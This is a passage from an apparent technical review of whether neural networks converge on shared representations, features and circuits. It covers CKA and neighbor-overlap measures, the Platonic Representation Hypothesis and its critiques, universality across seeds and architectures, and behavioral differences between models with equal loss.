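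Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the numbers in the tables instead of only the identities of the neighbors. After subtracting each network's average representation, one computes the inner product of every pair of inputs. If K_A and K_B are the resulting tables, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. The value ranges from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly doesn't change the value. Stretching one direction more than another does change it, and so does compressing all the long distances without altering their order. In the second case, every input keeps the same neighbors, so the overlap would still be 1.

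In an early use of such measures, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three simple tasks. The representations clustered by architecture under both CKA and a related measure, so architecture affected their geometry, at least in small networks.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that differences between networks' representations shrink as the networks improve. They think that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, images and text are shadows of the same objects.

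Some of their evidence came from older "stitching" experiments, which join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together image classifiers trained on different datasets, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better the language model, the more its nearest neighbors for each item overlapped with those in the vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of 10. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this and full overlap was noise or a real difference.

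They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and training favors simple solutions. They also proved that representations converge in an idealized world:

1. The world is a series of discrete events. Images and text each record every event, and each event has exactly one image and one text.
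2. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant, log [P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))], which measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict.
3. One-to-one recording preserves these probabilities, so the value is the same for two images as for the two matching texts.
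4. A network trained on images and one trained on text therefore end up with the same table of similarities.

The first step fails for real captions because they leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and report that more detailed captions increased the agreement.

The less formal reasons depend on a best representation existing and on training finding it. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects that universality presupposes this kind of global optimality. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a model in which networks align perfectly, even though most of the model's global minima (the weight settings with the lowest possible loss) are not platonic. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a shared representation in that model, and training has to favor the minima that produce one.

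### How size inflates the scores

Larger models can also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Width can raise CKA even between unrelated representations when there are many dimensions and few inputs. The expected CKA of unrelated representations is about their effective dimension (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary appreciably) divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would have a CKA of about 0.05 if their effective dimension were 50, and about 0.20 if it were 200. Width affects neighbor overlap much less because the overlap expected by chance depends only on n and the number of neighbors, k.

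The other is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers should match, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models give more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the highest score again, and repeat this many times. If c is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

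$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall geometry.

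### Agreement on larger test sets

Even the agreement about neighbors may be fairly coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, and they may have little in common with it because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbor of a car might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but one with a caption about the same model of car for a language model.

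Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the set from which neighbors are drawn. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still more than ten thousand times the chance level, but identical representations would have an overlap of 1 at any size. When k grew with the set to always cover the nearest 1%, the overlap remained stable. Two vision models or two language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets, so a dense test set doesn't eliminate agreement by itself.

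The tendency of better language models to agree more with the vision model also depended on the scale of the comparison. With a million items, it disappeared when the comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbors but remained when it used the nearest 1%. Even in the original setup, newer language models showed less agreement than the old trend predicted from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when ability was measured with two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction.

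The missing detail might be due to short captions, so Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labeled photographs. They ranked all the distances in each model and correlated the rankings. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between closely related vision models. Fine detail matched well among language models and among vision models, so each kind of model seems to organize it consistently but differently from the other.

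### Relations, distances and the strength of the test

Of the measures that Gröger and colleagues compared, neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, the measure connects all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the shortest total length, and then counts the links that two models share.

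On the same kind of test with 204 pairs, this overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbor overlap did. You et al. then gave a shared link or neighbor less credit if the two models disagreed about the distance between the inputs. With the penalty set so that a 10% disagreement reduced the credit to 39%, both scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original values. The trend with model size also flattened as the penalty became stricter. They concluded that models converge on relations between inputs at both scales, but much less on distances.

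*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) argues that all these studies could be describing the same representations, because the studies' tests differ in strength. If two models agree on every distance, they also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every set of neighbors and on the spanning tree. The reverse does not hold. The original hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, but its main evidence comes from neighbor overlap, one of the weakest tests.

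Shi and colleagues also found that the agreement between spanning trees is mostly local. A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The remaining shared links were usually more common than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that they became more common as models grew. The overall score therefore overstates the spanning-tree evidence for global convergence.

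Their most important criticism concerns the correction for chance. The threshold c comes from the highest score after shuffling, which the layers with the largest effective dimension tend to produce. These may not be the layers that match best when the captions are in the right order. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.55 against a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.29 and 0.25, so the large model ranks below the small one even though its uncorrected score is higher.

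Shi and colleagues measured how the highest CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. A trend of 1 means the score always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The correction removed or reversed the trend in the families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. When the compared layers were chosen in advance, from either the middle or the end of each network, the corrected trend kept its original sign in all four families. This undermines the claim that global convergence was mostly an illusion, but it doesn't show that global convergence is real. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each come from only three model sizes, too few for statistical significance.

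The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues capped extreme values before comparing models. With this step, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. When Shi and colleagues only scaled each representation to unit length, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbor-overlap trend is the one that remained after the correction for chance, so its sensitivity to a routine choice is a serious problem for both hypotheses.

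### Why networks might share only part of their structure

Training can leave the geometry of a representation undetermined even when it fixes the outputs. Suppose a network computes its output by multiplying a representation h by a matrix W. Replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, gives the same outputs. But unless V only rotates or uniformly rescales the representations, it changes the relative distances between them.

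Shi and colleagues studied this in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. They trained pairs of networks by plain gradient descent and checked whether their representations matched, within a small tolerance, on nearest neighbors, distances and CKA. None of the 48 pairs matched at any finite sample size. With weight decay, the pairs matched reliably once they had 4,096 examples.

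Larger networks didn't follow the theory as neatly. All 96 pairs of image classifiers trained without weight decay on 250,000 images agreed on neighbors, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. The training objective also mattered. They trained image networks with two contrastive objectives, which teach a network to tell related pairs from unrelated ones. All 64 pairs of networks trained with different objectives failed the test for shared neighbors, even with 500,000 images.

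In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (2026), Doshi, Zhou and colleagues suggest why networks would agree on some things and not others. They invented pairs of languages in which each sentence is generated from a single abstract symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with two others, each of those is replaced with two more, and after four levels there are 16 words. The languages in a pair share the rules at the upper levels but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels, much as translations share a meaning but not their words.

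The best way to predict the next word is to infer the abstract symbols from the words so far, then work back down to the word level. If successive layers carry out these steps, the representations of two translations should be most similar in the middle layers, where the network represents the shared symbols. Eight-layer transformers showed this pattern, including pairs trained separately on one language each. The similarity was weaker when the languages shared fewer levels, and it was never perfect, because a network must keep some language-specific detail to predict words.

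The theory also predicts that subtracting from each layer whatever a linear formula can predict from the previous layer should leave a newly computed part that is more similar across languages. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in pretrained language models. Their account also fits the coarse agreement between vision and language models, although their experiments did not include images.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes the stronger claim that representations in language and vision models approximately match up to a rotation. It compares internal directions, defined by their average effect on a model's output, rather than raw activations, and tests whether directions carried from one model to another have causal effects in both. A rotation preserves every distance, so a match of this kind would be much closer to the original hypothesis. But the directions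 that affect outputs could match across models while the raw activations differ in other ways.

### Shared directions in the weights

Researchers have also looked for convergence in the weights themselves. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, examined more than 1,200 models. For each architecture, they collected the weights of the same layer from many models, subtracted the average, and found the directions that accounted for most of the remaining variation. In 500 small add-on modules that adapt the language model Mistral-7B to different tasks, 16 or fewer directions captured most of the information in every layer.

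The shared directions were also useful for models that were not used to find them. Kaushik and colleagues took five such vision transformers and kept only the part of their weights that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace found from about 500 others. Average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%.

The similarity is less surprising because many of these models had a common origin. All 500 Mistral modules modify the same starting weights, so they share the same arrangement of neurons. Networks trained from scratch provide better evidence, but fewer of them were tested. In a test with nine image classifiers, restricting the weights to a shared subspace reduced average accuracy from 81.0% to 77.9%.

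The subspaces are specific to an architecture, and Kaushik and colleagues note that no current method can compare them between architectures. Within one architecture, the weight subspace is supposed to depend little on the data or task. Under the Platonic hypothesis, nearly the reverse holds for representations, which depend on the world behind the data but not on the architecture. Both could be true, because networks with very different weights can produce similar representations. But the weight result gives no reason to treat a transformer and a convolutional network as interchangeable.

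### Growing similarity is not yet a universality class

Similarity that increases with scale is also not enough to establish a universality class. In physics, establishing one requires an explicit coarse-graining, a limit that systems approach under it, and exponents that follow from that limit. Nobody has identified these for learned representations.

The hierarchy of Doshi and colleagues is the closest analogue to coarse-graining. Moving up a level replaces two symbols with one, much as a block of spins becomes a single spin, and the differences between the two languages disappear as one moves up. But this procedure simplifies the data and doesn't turn a large network into an equivalent smaller one. The languages also become alike because Doshi and colleagues gave them the same rules at the upper levels, whereas repeated coarse-graining of a magnet leads different starting interactions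 to the same fixed point.

Koepke and colleagues found that simplifying the representations themselves also increases agreement. The correlation between the distance rankings of vision and language models peaked at 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model's representations, and fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. This slightly resembles the loss of irrelevant detail. However, they discarded directions only once, according to how much the inputs varied along them, and had no rule for how the remaining description should change if they repeated the step.

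How fast neighbor overlap falls as the test set grows depends on which models one compares. With k fixed at 10, Shi and colleagues measured the slope of this decline on logarithmic axes for sets of 256 to 16,384 images. The median slope was −0.57 for pairs of a vision model and a language model, −0.21 for pairs of vision models, and −0.01 for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed. Unrelated models would have a slope of −1. These slopes therefore don't provide a single exponent for all large networks, and no one has shown that they approach a common value as models grow.

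It is just as uncertain whether an overlap that rises with model size would approach 1 or level off because captions and pictures contain different information. Simon and colleagues write that it is not fully known in which settings representations converge, or how far. They also point out that if the internal structure of networks mainly reflects their data, then studying networks may amount to studying the data. Models trained on overlapping parts of the internet could become similar just because they share data, without any universality in how networks learn.

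Carbon dioxide and a magnet belong to the same universality class even though their microscopic parts are completely different. Convergence of representations would instead mean that the networks' internal states become alike. If the convergence were strong enough, researchers could apply what they learned from the inside of one model to others, though they would still have to examine that first model. They would also need to know whether individual features and circuits match, which none of these similarity scores can establish.

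## Whether features and circuits recur across training runs and architectures

Olah and colleagues state the universality hypothesis in interpretability research as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Testing it requires examining the internals of at least two networks, and most circuit studies examine only one. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium or in the same model trained from another seed.

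"Analogous" could mean, for example, that two networks run the same algorithm on different features, or that they have the same features but spread them over different neurons and attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer). The case for universality is strongest for algorithms and weakest for individual neurons.

### Networks that share an algorithm

The clearest example comes from very small networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on group operations such as addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock with 113 positions. The trained networks add two numbers a and b roughly as follows:

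1. Represent each number a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies.
2. Combine the values for a and b into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/113.
3. Give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.
4. Add up the scores for all the frequencies, so that a wrong answer that nearly ties at one frequency loses at another.

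This description accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in the output scores of four networks that differed only in their seed. But the networks used different sets of frequencies. One used 16, 30 and 56; another used 43, 49, 52 and 53; a third used 19, 25, 33 and 56; and the last used 11, 12 and 18. The only match among the six pairs of networks was 56. If each set had been drawn at random from the 56 distinct frequencies available, one would expect about 1.3 matches.

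Results like this led to a distinction between strong and weak universality. Under strong universality, every network trained on a task learns the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, networks share a family of algorithms, but each run can learn a different member of it. The modular-addition networks fit only the weak form, fairly clearly because 113 is prime and relabeling the inputs can therefore turn any frequency into any other. Random initialization does not distinguish between labels, so it favors no frequency in advance, much as nothing determines whether a magnet cooled without an outside field will point up or down.

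Whether two networks run the same algorithm also depends on how much detail the description includes. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that modest changes to the architecture seemed to produce different algorithms for modular addition, an apparent counterexample to even the weak hypothesis. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that all these architectures arrange their inputs on the same class of geometric shapes, and concludes that they are not a counterexample.

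In language models, the best-studied algorithm is induction, which predicts that a repeated token A will be followed by the same token B as before. A transformer does this with two attention heads. The first records at B's position that the previous token was A, and the second, at the later A, looks up that position and copies B. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for the same circuit in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention heads. They replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from an altered text and measured how much the correct token's score fell.

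Wang and colleagues found that a short convolution in layer 17 of Mamba's 24 layers merges the information about A and B and writes it into the model's running state, where it is available when A appears again. Both architectures therefore store the pair and later use A to retrieve B, but with different components. The timing also differs, because Mamba writes the pair one token after B, which the researchers couldn't explain. They judged the circuits analogous by inspection and had no numerical measure of the similarity.

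Algorithms also seem to outlast the components that carry them out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) followed several circuits through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithms stayed the same while the individual components fluctuated. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) mapped how the attention heads of a 3-million-parameter transformer affect the prediction of different kinds of tokens, such as numbers or word endings. The maps from four seeds had a similar layout, although this too was judged by eye.

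### Features, and the limits of the tool that finds them

Wang and colleagues also compared the features that sparse autoencoders learn as directions. They trained one autoencoder, with 24,576 features, on every layer of Mamba and of Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. They then repeated the search on models more closely related to Pythia-160M.

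| What Pythia-160M's features were matched against | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders trained on the same model | 0.81 |
| The same architecture trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed. This is good evidence that Mamba and the transformer Pythia learn similar features, but most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 comes from the autoencoders themselves, which limits how small a difference between models this method can detect. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature, but these were usually simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Both models read the same tokens, so they would be likely to share those features whatever else they learned. Pairs that responded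 to more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

Other studies have measured the instability of sparse autoencoders directly by training several on one fixed model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if the cosine between its direction and that of a feature in that run was at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the runs. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the models, dictionary sizes and matching methods differed.

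The 75% average combines many features that recurred in nearly every run with a smaller group that almost never did. The unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them barely affected the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. If several properties vary together within a plane, many pairs of axes describe that plane equally well, and each autoencoder may learn a different pair. Shi and colleagues expect an autoencoder's initialization and regularization to affect agreement on single directions more than agreement on such regions.

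A missing match therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a feature. A match can also be misleading if we don't know what score to expect by chance. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of the features in Mamba-130M align with one in Pythia-70M. The score for a pair of features is the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. All the scores were between 0.23 and 0.41, and the researchers took their cutoff for "aligned", 0.35, from that range. A feature active on every token would score 0.4 against any feature active on 40% of them, so without a comparison with chance, the 99.98% is little evidence that the two models share features.

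### Features that match only after a rotation

The same feature could point in different directions in two networks because each network's axes are arbitrary. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70M and on a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed usually failed on another, and in most layers its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation every time. After McCann aligned the two networks' activations with a single fitted rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

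That recovery is weaker evidence of matching features than it seems. In the bracket model, McCann also gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it explained 94% to 98% of the variance in the noise. A good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotated activations vary by similar amounts in similar directions.

A stricter test is whether each feature activates on the same tokens in both networks. For Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. So the choice of axes explains some of the difference between seeds, but much of it remains after the rotation.

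Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation account. Autoencoders trained separately on two Pythia seeds had feature directions that matched well without any rotation, with an average best cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers. But McCann also found that the rotation between seeds was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. In 512 dimensions, a randomly rotated direction should have a cosine of only about 0.2 with the closest of 4,096 features. Autoencoders that started with the same directions and barely changed them would produce a match above 0.9 whatever the networks had learned.

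Searching for shared features in both models at once may avoid some of these problems. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* trains one set of features jointly on two large vision models. A few hundred shared features reproduce 89% to 98% of the accuracy of the full circuits in each model. This shows that a common description can work for both models, but not that studying each model separately would yield the same description.

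### Individual neurons and attention heads

Agreement is much rarer for single neurons. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 models by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal across random seeds. When Wang and colleagues matched each neuron in Pythia with its nearest equivalent in Mamba, they found almost no similarity.

Attention heads are easier to compare because a head's attention pattern is a table of weights between tokens, and the tokens are the same for every network. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 transformer configurations with 7 million to 124 million parameters, using 50 seeds for most configurations and 5 for the largest. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern, measured by cosine similarity, in the same layer of every other network,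 then averaged these similarities.

In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. In later layers, heads that varied more between seeds tended to matter more to the model's predictions, though this correlation was weak.

A similarity of 0.70 is also weaker agreement than it sounds, because attention weights are never negative and always sum to 1 for each token, so even heads that function differently overlap. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the text so far and a head that attends only to the first token have a similarity of 0.54 on a ten-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, and part of that fall may come from the similarity measure.

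Switching the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which adds a separate weight decay, also made the heads of deeper models noticeably more stable across seeds, with almost no change in performance. Two laboratories could therefore train equally good models and find different amounts of agreement between seeds because they used different optimizers.

Heads may also be the wrong unit to match. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into small components with specific roles. In the attention layers, these components typically spanned several heads. If two networks divide the same computation differently among several heads, matching heads one by one would miss that they share it.

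### Different circuits for one mechanism

Automated searches for circuits raise a similar problem. A common method deletes a network's connections one at a time and restores a connection only if deleting it noticeably changes the output. The remaining connections form the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran such a search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence of rare words, common words or something in between. They ran three searches for each kind of input and obtained 75 circuits.

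The circuits' connections varied with word frequency, but this hardly affected what the circuits did. In the largest model, two circuits found with words of similar frequency shared about 56% of their connections, compared with about 54% for words of different frequency, a statistically reliable difference. Adding the connections unique to one frequency band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

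To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the same tests distinguished the two mechanisms. The low overlap in Pythia therefore comes mostly from the search, which selects among many interchangeable connections. All of these comparisons were within a single trained model, so they don't show that different seeds share a mechanism, but they do show that counting shared connections is a poor way to find out. Two circuits from the same network can overlap by only 56%, so an equally low overlap between two seeds isn't evidence that the seeds work differently.

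### Traces of training order

Networks that finish training on the same data and reach nearly the same accuracy can still differ internally because of earlier training. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, September 2026) trained pairs of small convolutional networks, each with about 420,000 parameters, to recognize handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

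In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two networks had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, both at 97% or higher. Their representations still differed by an average of 0.139, measured as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, where 0 means perfect agreement. The matched networks also gave different answers on 3.06% of the test images.

More training didn't remove the difference. In five pairs that trained together for 50,000 steps, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end, though five pairs are too few to establish an increase. The networks still disagreed on 2.93% of the images. Their error rates were 1.52% and 1.68%, which add up to 3.20%, so both were wrong on at most 0.27% of the images, and most of their mistakes were on different images.

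The effect also appeared when both networks saw all ten digits from the start and only the order of upright and rotated images differed. Replacing the ordinary ReLU with a leaky one reduced the effect from 0.155 to 0.115 on average. The two representations contained nearly the same information about the digits, since new classifiers trained on them performed equally well when given enough examples. The experiment shows that early differences can survive a long period of identical training, but it doesn't show that order is special, since a different seed might leave just as large a difference.

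### Whether agreement rises with abstraction

Across these studies, networks seem to agree more as the description becomes more abstract, but figures from different studies can't be ranked directly. Bali and colleagues' 0.70 for attention heads is close to Wang and colleagues' 0.74 for features only because they measure different things. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and they support the pattern. Between Pythia and Mamba, features matched far better than neurons under the same correlation measure. Activity patterns matched better after a rotation. Unstable features rarely recurred individually, but they lay in a region that did recur.

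Some of the increase in agreement between networks at more abstract levels of description is guaranteed. A more abstract description ignores some of the ways two networks can differ, so agreement can hardly fall, and a rotation fitted to make two sets of activations similar will usually succeed to some extent. At the most abstract level, every good language model predicts the next token, but this description doesn't explain how. It is more useful to test whether networks agree more than the task requires. In modular addition, for example, a network that only memorized its training examples would fail on new sums, and there may be few other ways to succeed. Networks could then share an algorithm more because there are few alternatives than because of a general tendency of training.

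The evidence also comes mostly from small models. Pythia-160M is one of the larger models whose features have been compared across seeds, and the Microsoft model whose loss curve Bu and colleagues forecast has about 17,500 times as many parameters. The few available trends suggest that networks differ more as they grow, whereas differences between magnets fade at larger scales. Attention heads matched less closely in deeper models, and the share of connections that two searches had in common fell from 89% in the smallest Pythia model to 56% in the largest, although the search method partly explains the drop.

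The recurrence of features and circuits across networks is a looser similarity than universality in physics. Moving from neurons to features to algorithms resembles coarse-graining, but researchers choose each level by hand, and no rule produces the next level from the one before or predicts how quickly differences should disappear. Modular addition comes closest, because the symmetry of the task determines the possible frequencies before training, much as the symmetry of a magnet helps determine its universality class. Even there, the theory doesn't predict which frequencies a particular network will use, so someone who has fully worked out one network knows what to look for in the next but still has to inspect it. Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may fail to carry over to others.

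## Models with the same loss that behave differently

Two networks with the same loss but different internals may also behave differently, because average loss over many tokens hardly constrains the loss on any rare kind of token. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a digit of a phone number that appeared earlier in the same text. Model A gives each of these digits a probability of 0.99, while model B gives it 0.1, no better than guessing. B's loss on the digits is 2.30 instead of 0.01, but this raises its average loss by only 0.0023, about a ninth of the usual variation between seeds. The two models still have the same average loss if B gives every other token a probability 0.23% higher than A does. But A will repeat a ten-digit number correctly about 90% of the time, and B about once in ten billion attempts.

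A shared exponent constrains behavior even less, since models with the same exponent can have different losses.

### Models that differ only by seed

The cleanest comparisons change only the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembles ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy at each size was consistent across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs. The loss spiked during both of those runs, so the problem was visible in the loss curves.

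The individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5 early in training and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, as it is with four equally popular answers, two seeds chose the same answer on about 62.5% of the questions. These models are small, so much of the disagreement may come from questions on which they were close to guessing.

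Even a difference in accuracy between seeds can come from the particular questions in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) two sizes of BERT, an early pretrained language model, 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar questions was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from the choice of test questions. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences between the runs.

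The best-known differences between seeds appear on questions unlike the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on standard questions, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

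McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on questions designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will conclude that it does if it assumes a sentence implies anything made from the same words. The models' accuracy on such questions ranged from 0% to 66%. Both this shortcut and a grasp of grammar work well on standard questions, so training did not reliably produce one rather than the other.

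D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. According to *Position*, the problem also arises near the point where an ability first emerges, where models trained from different seeds fall into clusters that generalize differently and have different internal mechanisms.

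### Copying from earlier text

Differences between architectures can be more systematic than differences between seeds. A transformer can attend to every earlier token, while Mamba has only its fixed-size state. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a fixed-size state limits copying. A string of L random tokens from a vocabulary of V symbols contains L log₂ V bits. If the state is more than one bit smaller than the string, the model must fail to copy more than half of such strings. A two-layer transformer can copy very long strings using a form of induction that matches the last few tokens instead of only the last one.

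This limit is fairly loose in practice, since a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues therefore also tested Pythia and Mamba models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on the same text. Mamba generally had a slightly lower loss at a given size. But when the models had to look up a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia did better than the largest Mamba. The largest Mamba also never correctly copied a shuffled 300-token text.

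A related experiment by Jelassi and colleagues helps explain the failure. They trained models to find a short sequence in a longer string and report what followed it. When the sequence came before the string, Mamba succeeded at every length tested, because it could ignore everything that didn't match. When the sequence came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training, because it had to store the text before receiving the sequence to look for. Wang and colleagues found analogous induction circuits in Mamba and a transformer, so models that share an algorithm can still differ in how well they copy.

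Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, repeated the comparison with a newer recurrent design, the gated DeltaNet. They compared a transformer with a purely recurrent network, each with about a billion parameters and trained on the same data. Late in training, the two had roughly the same average loss, but the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence. Its loss was lower than the transformer's on nouns, verbs and other content words that did not continue a repeated sequence, which offset the difference. Li and Merrill limited the content-word comparison to word types on which a model with recurrent layers had already done well, so the advantage is probably smaller for other words.

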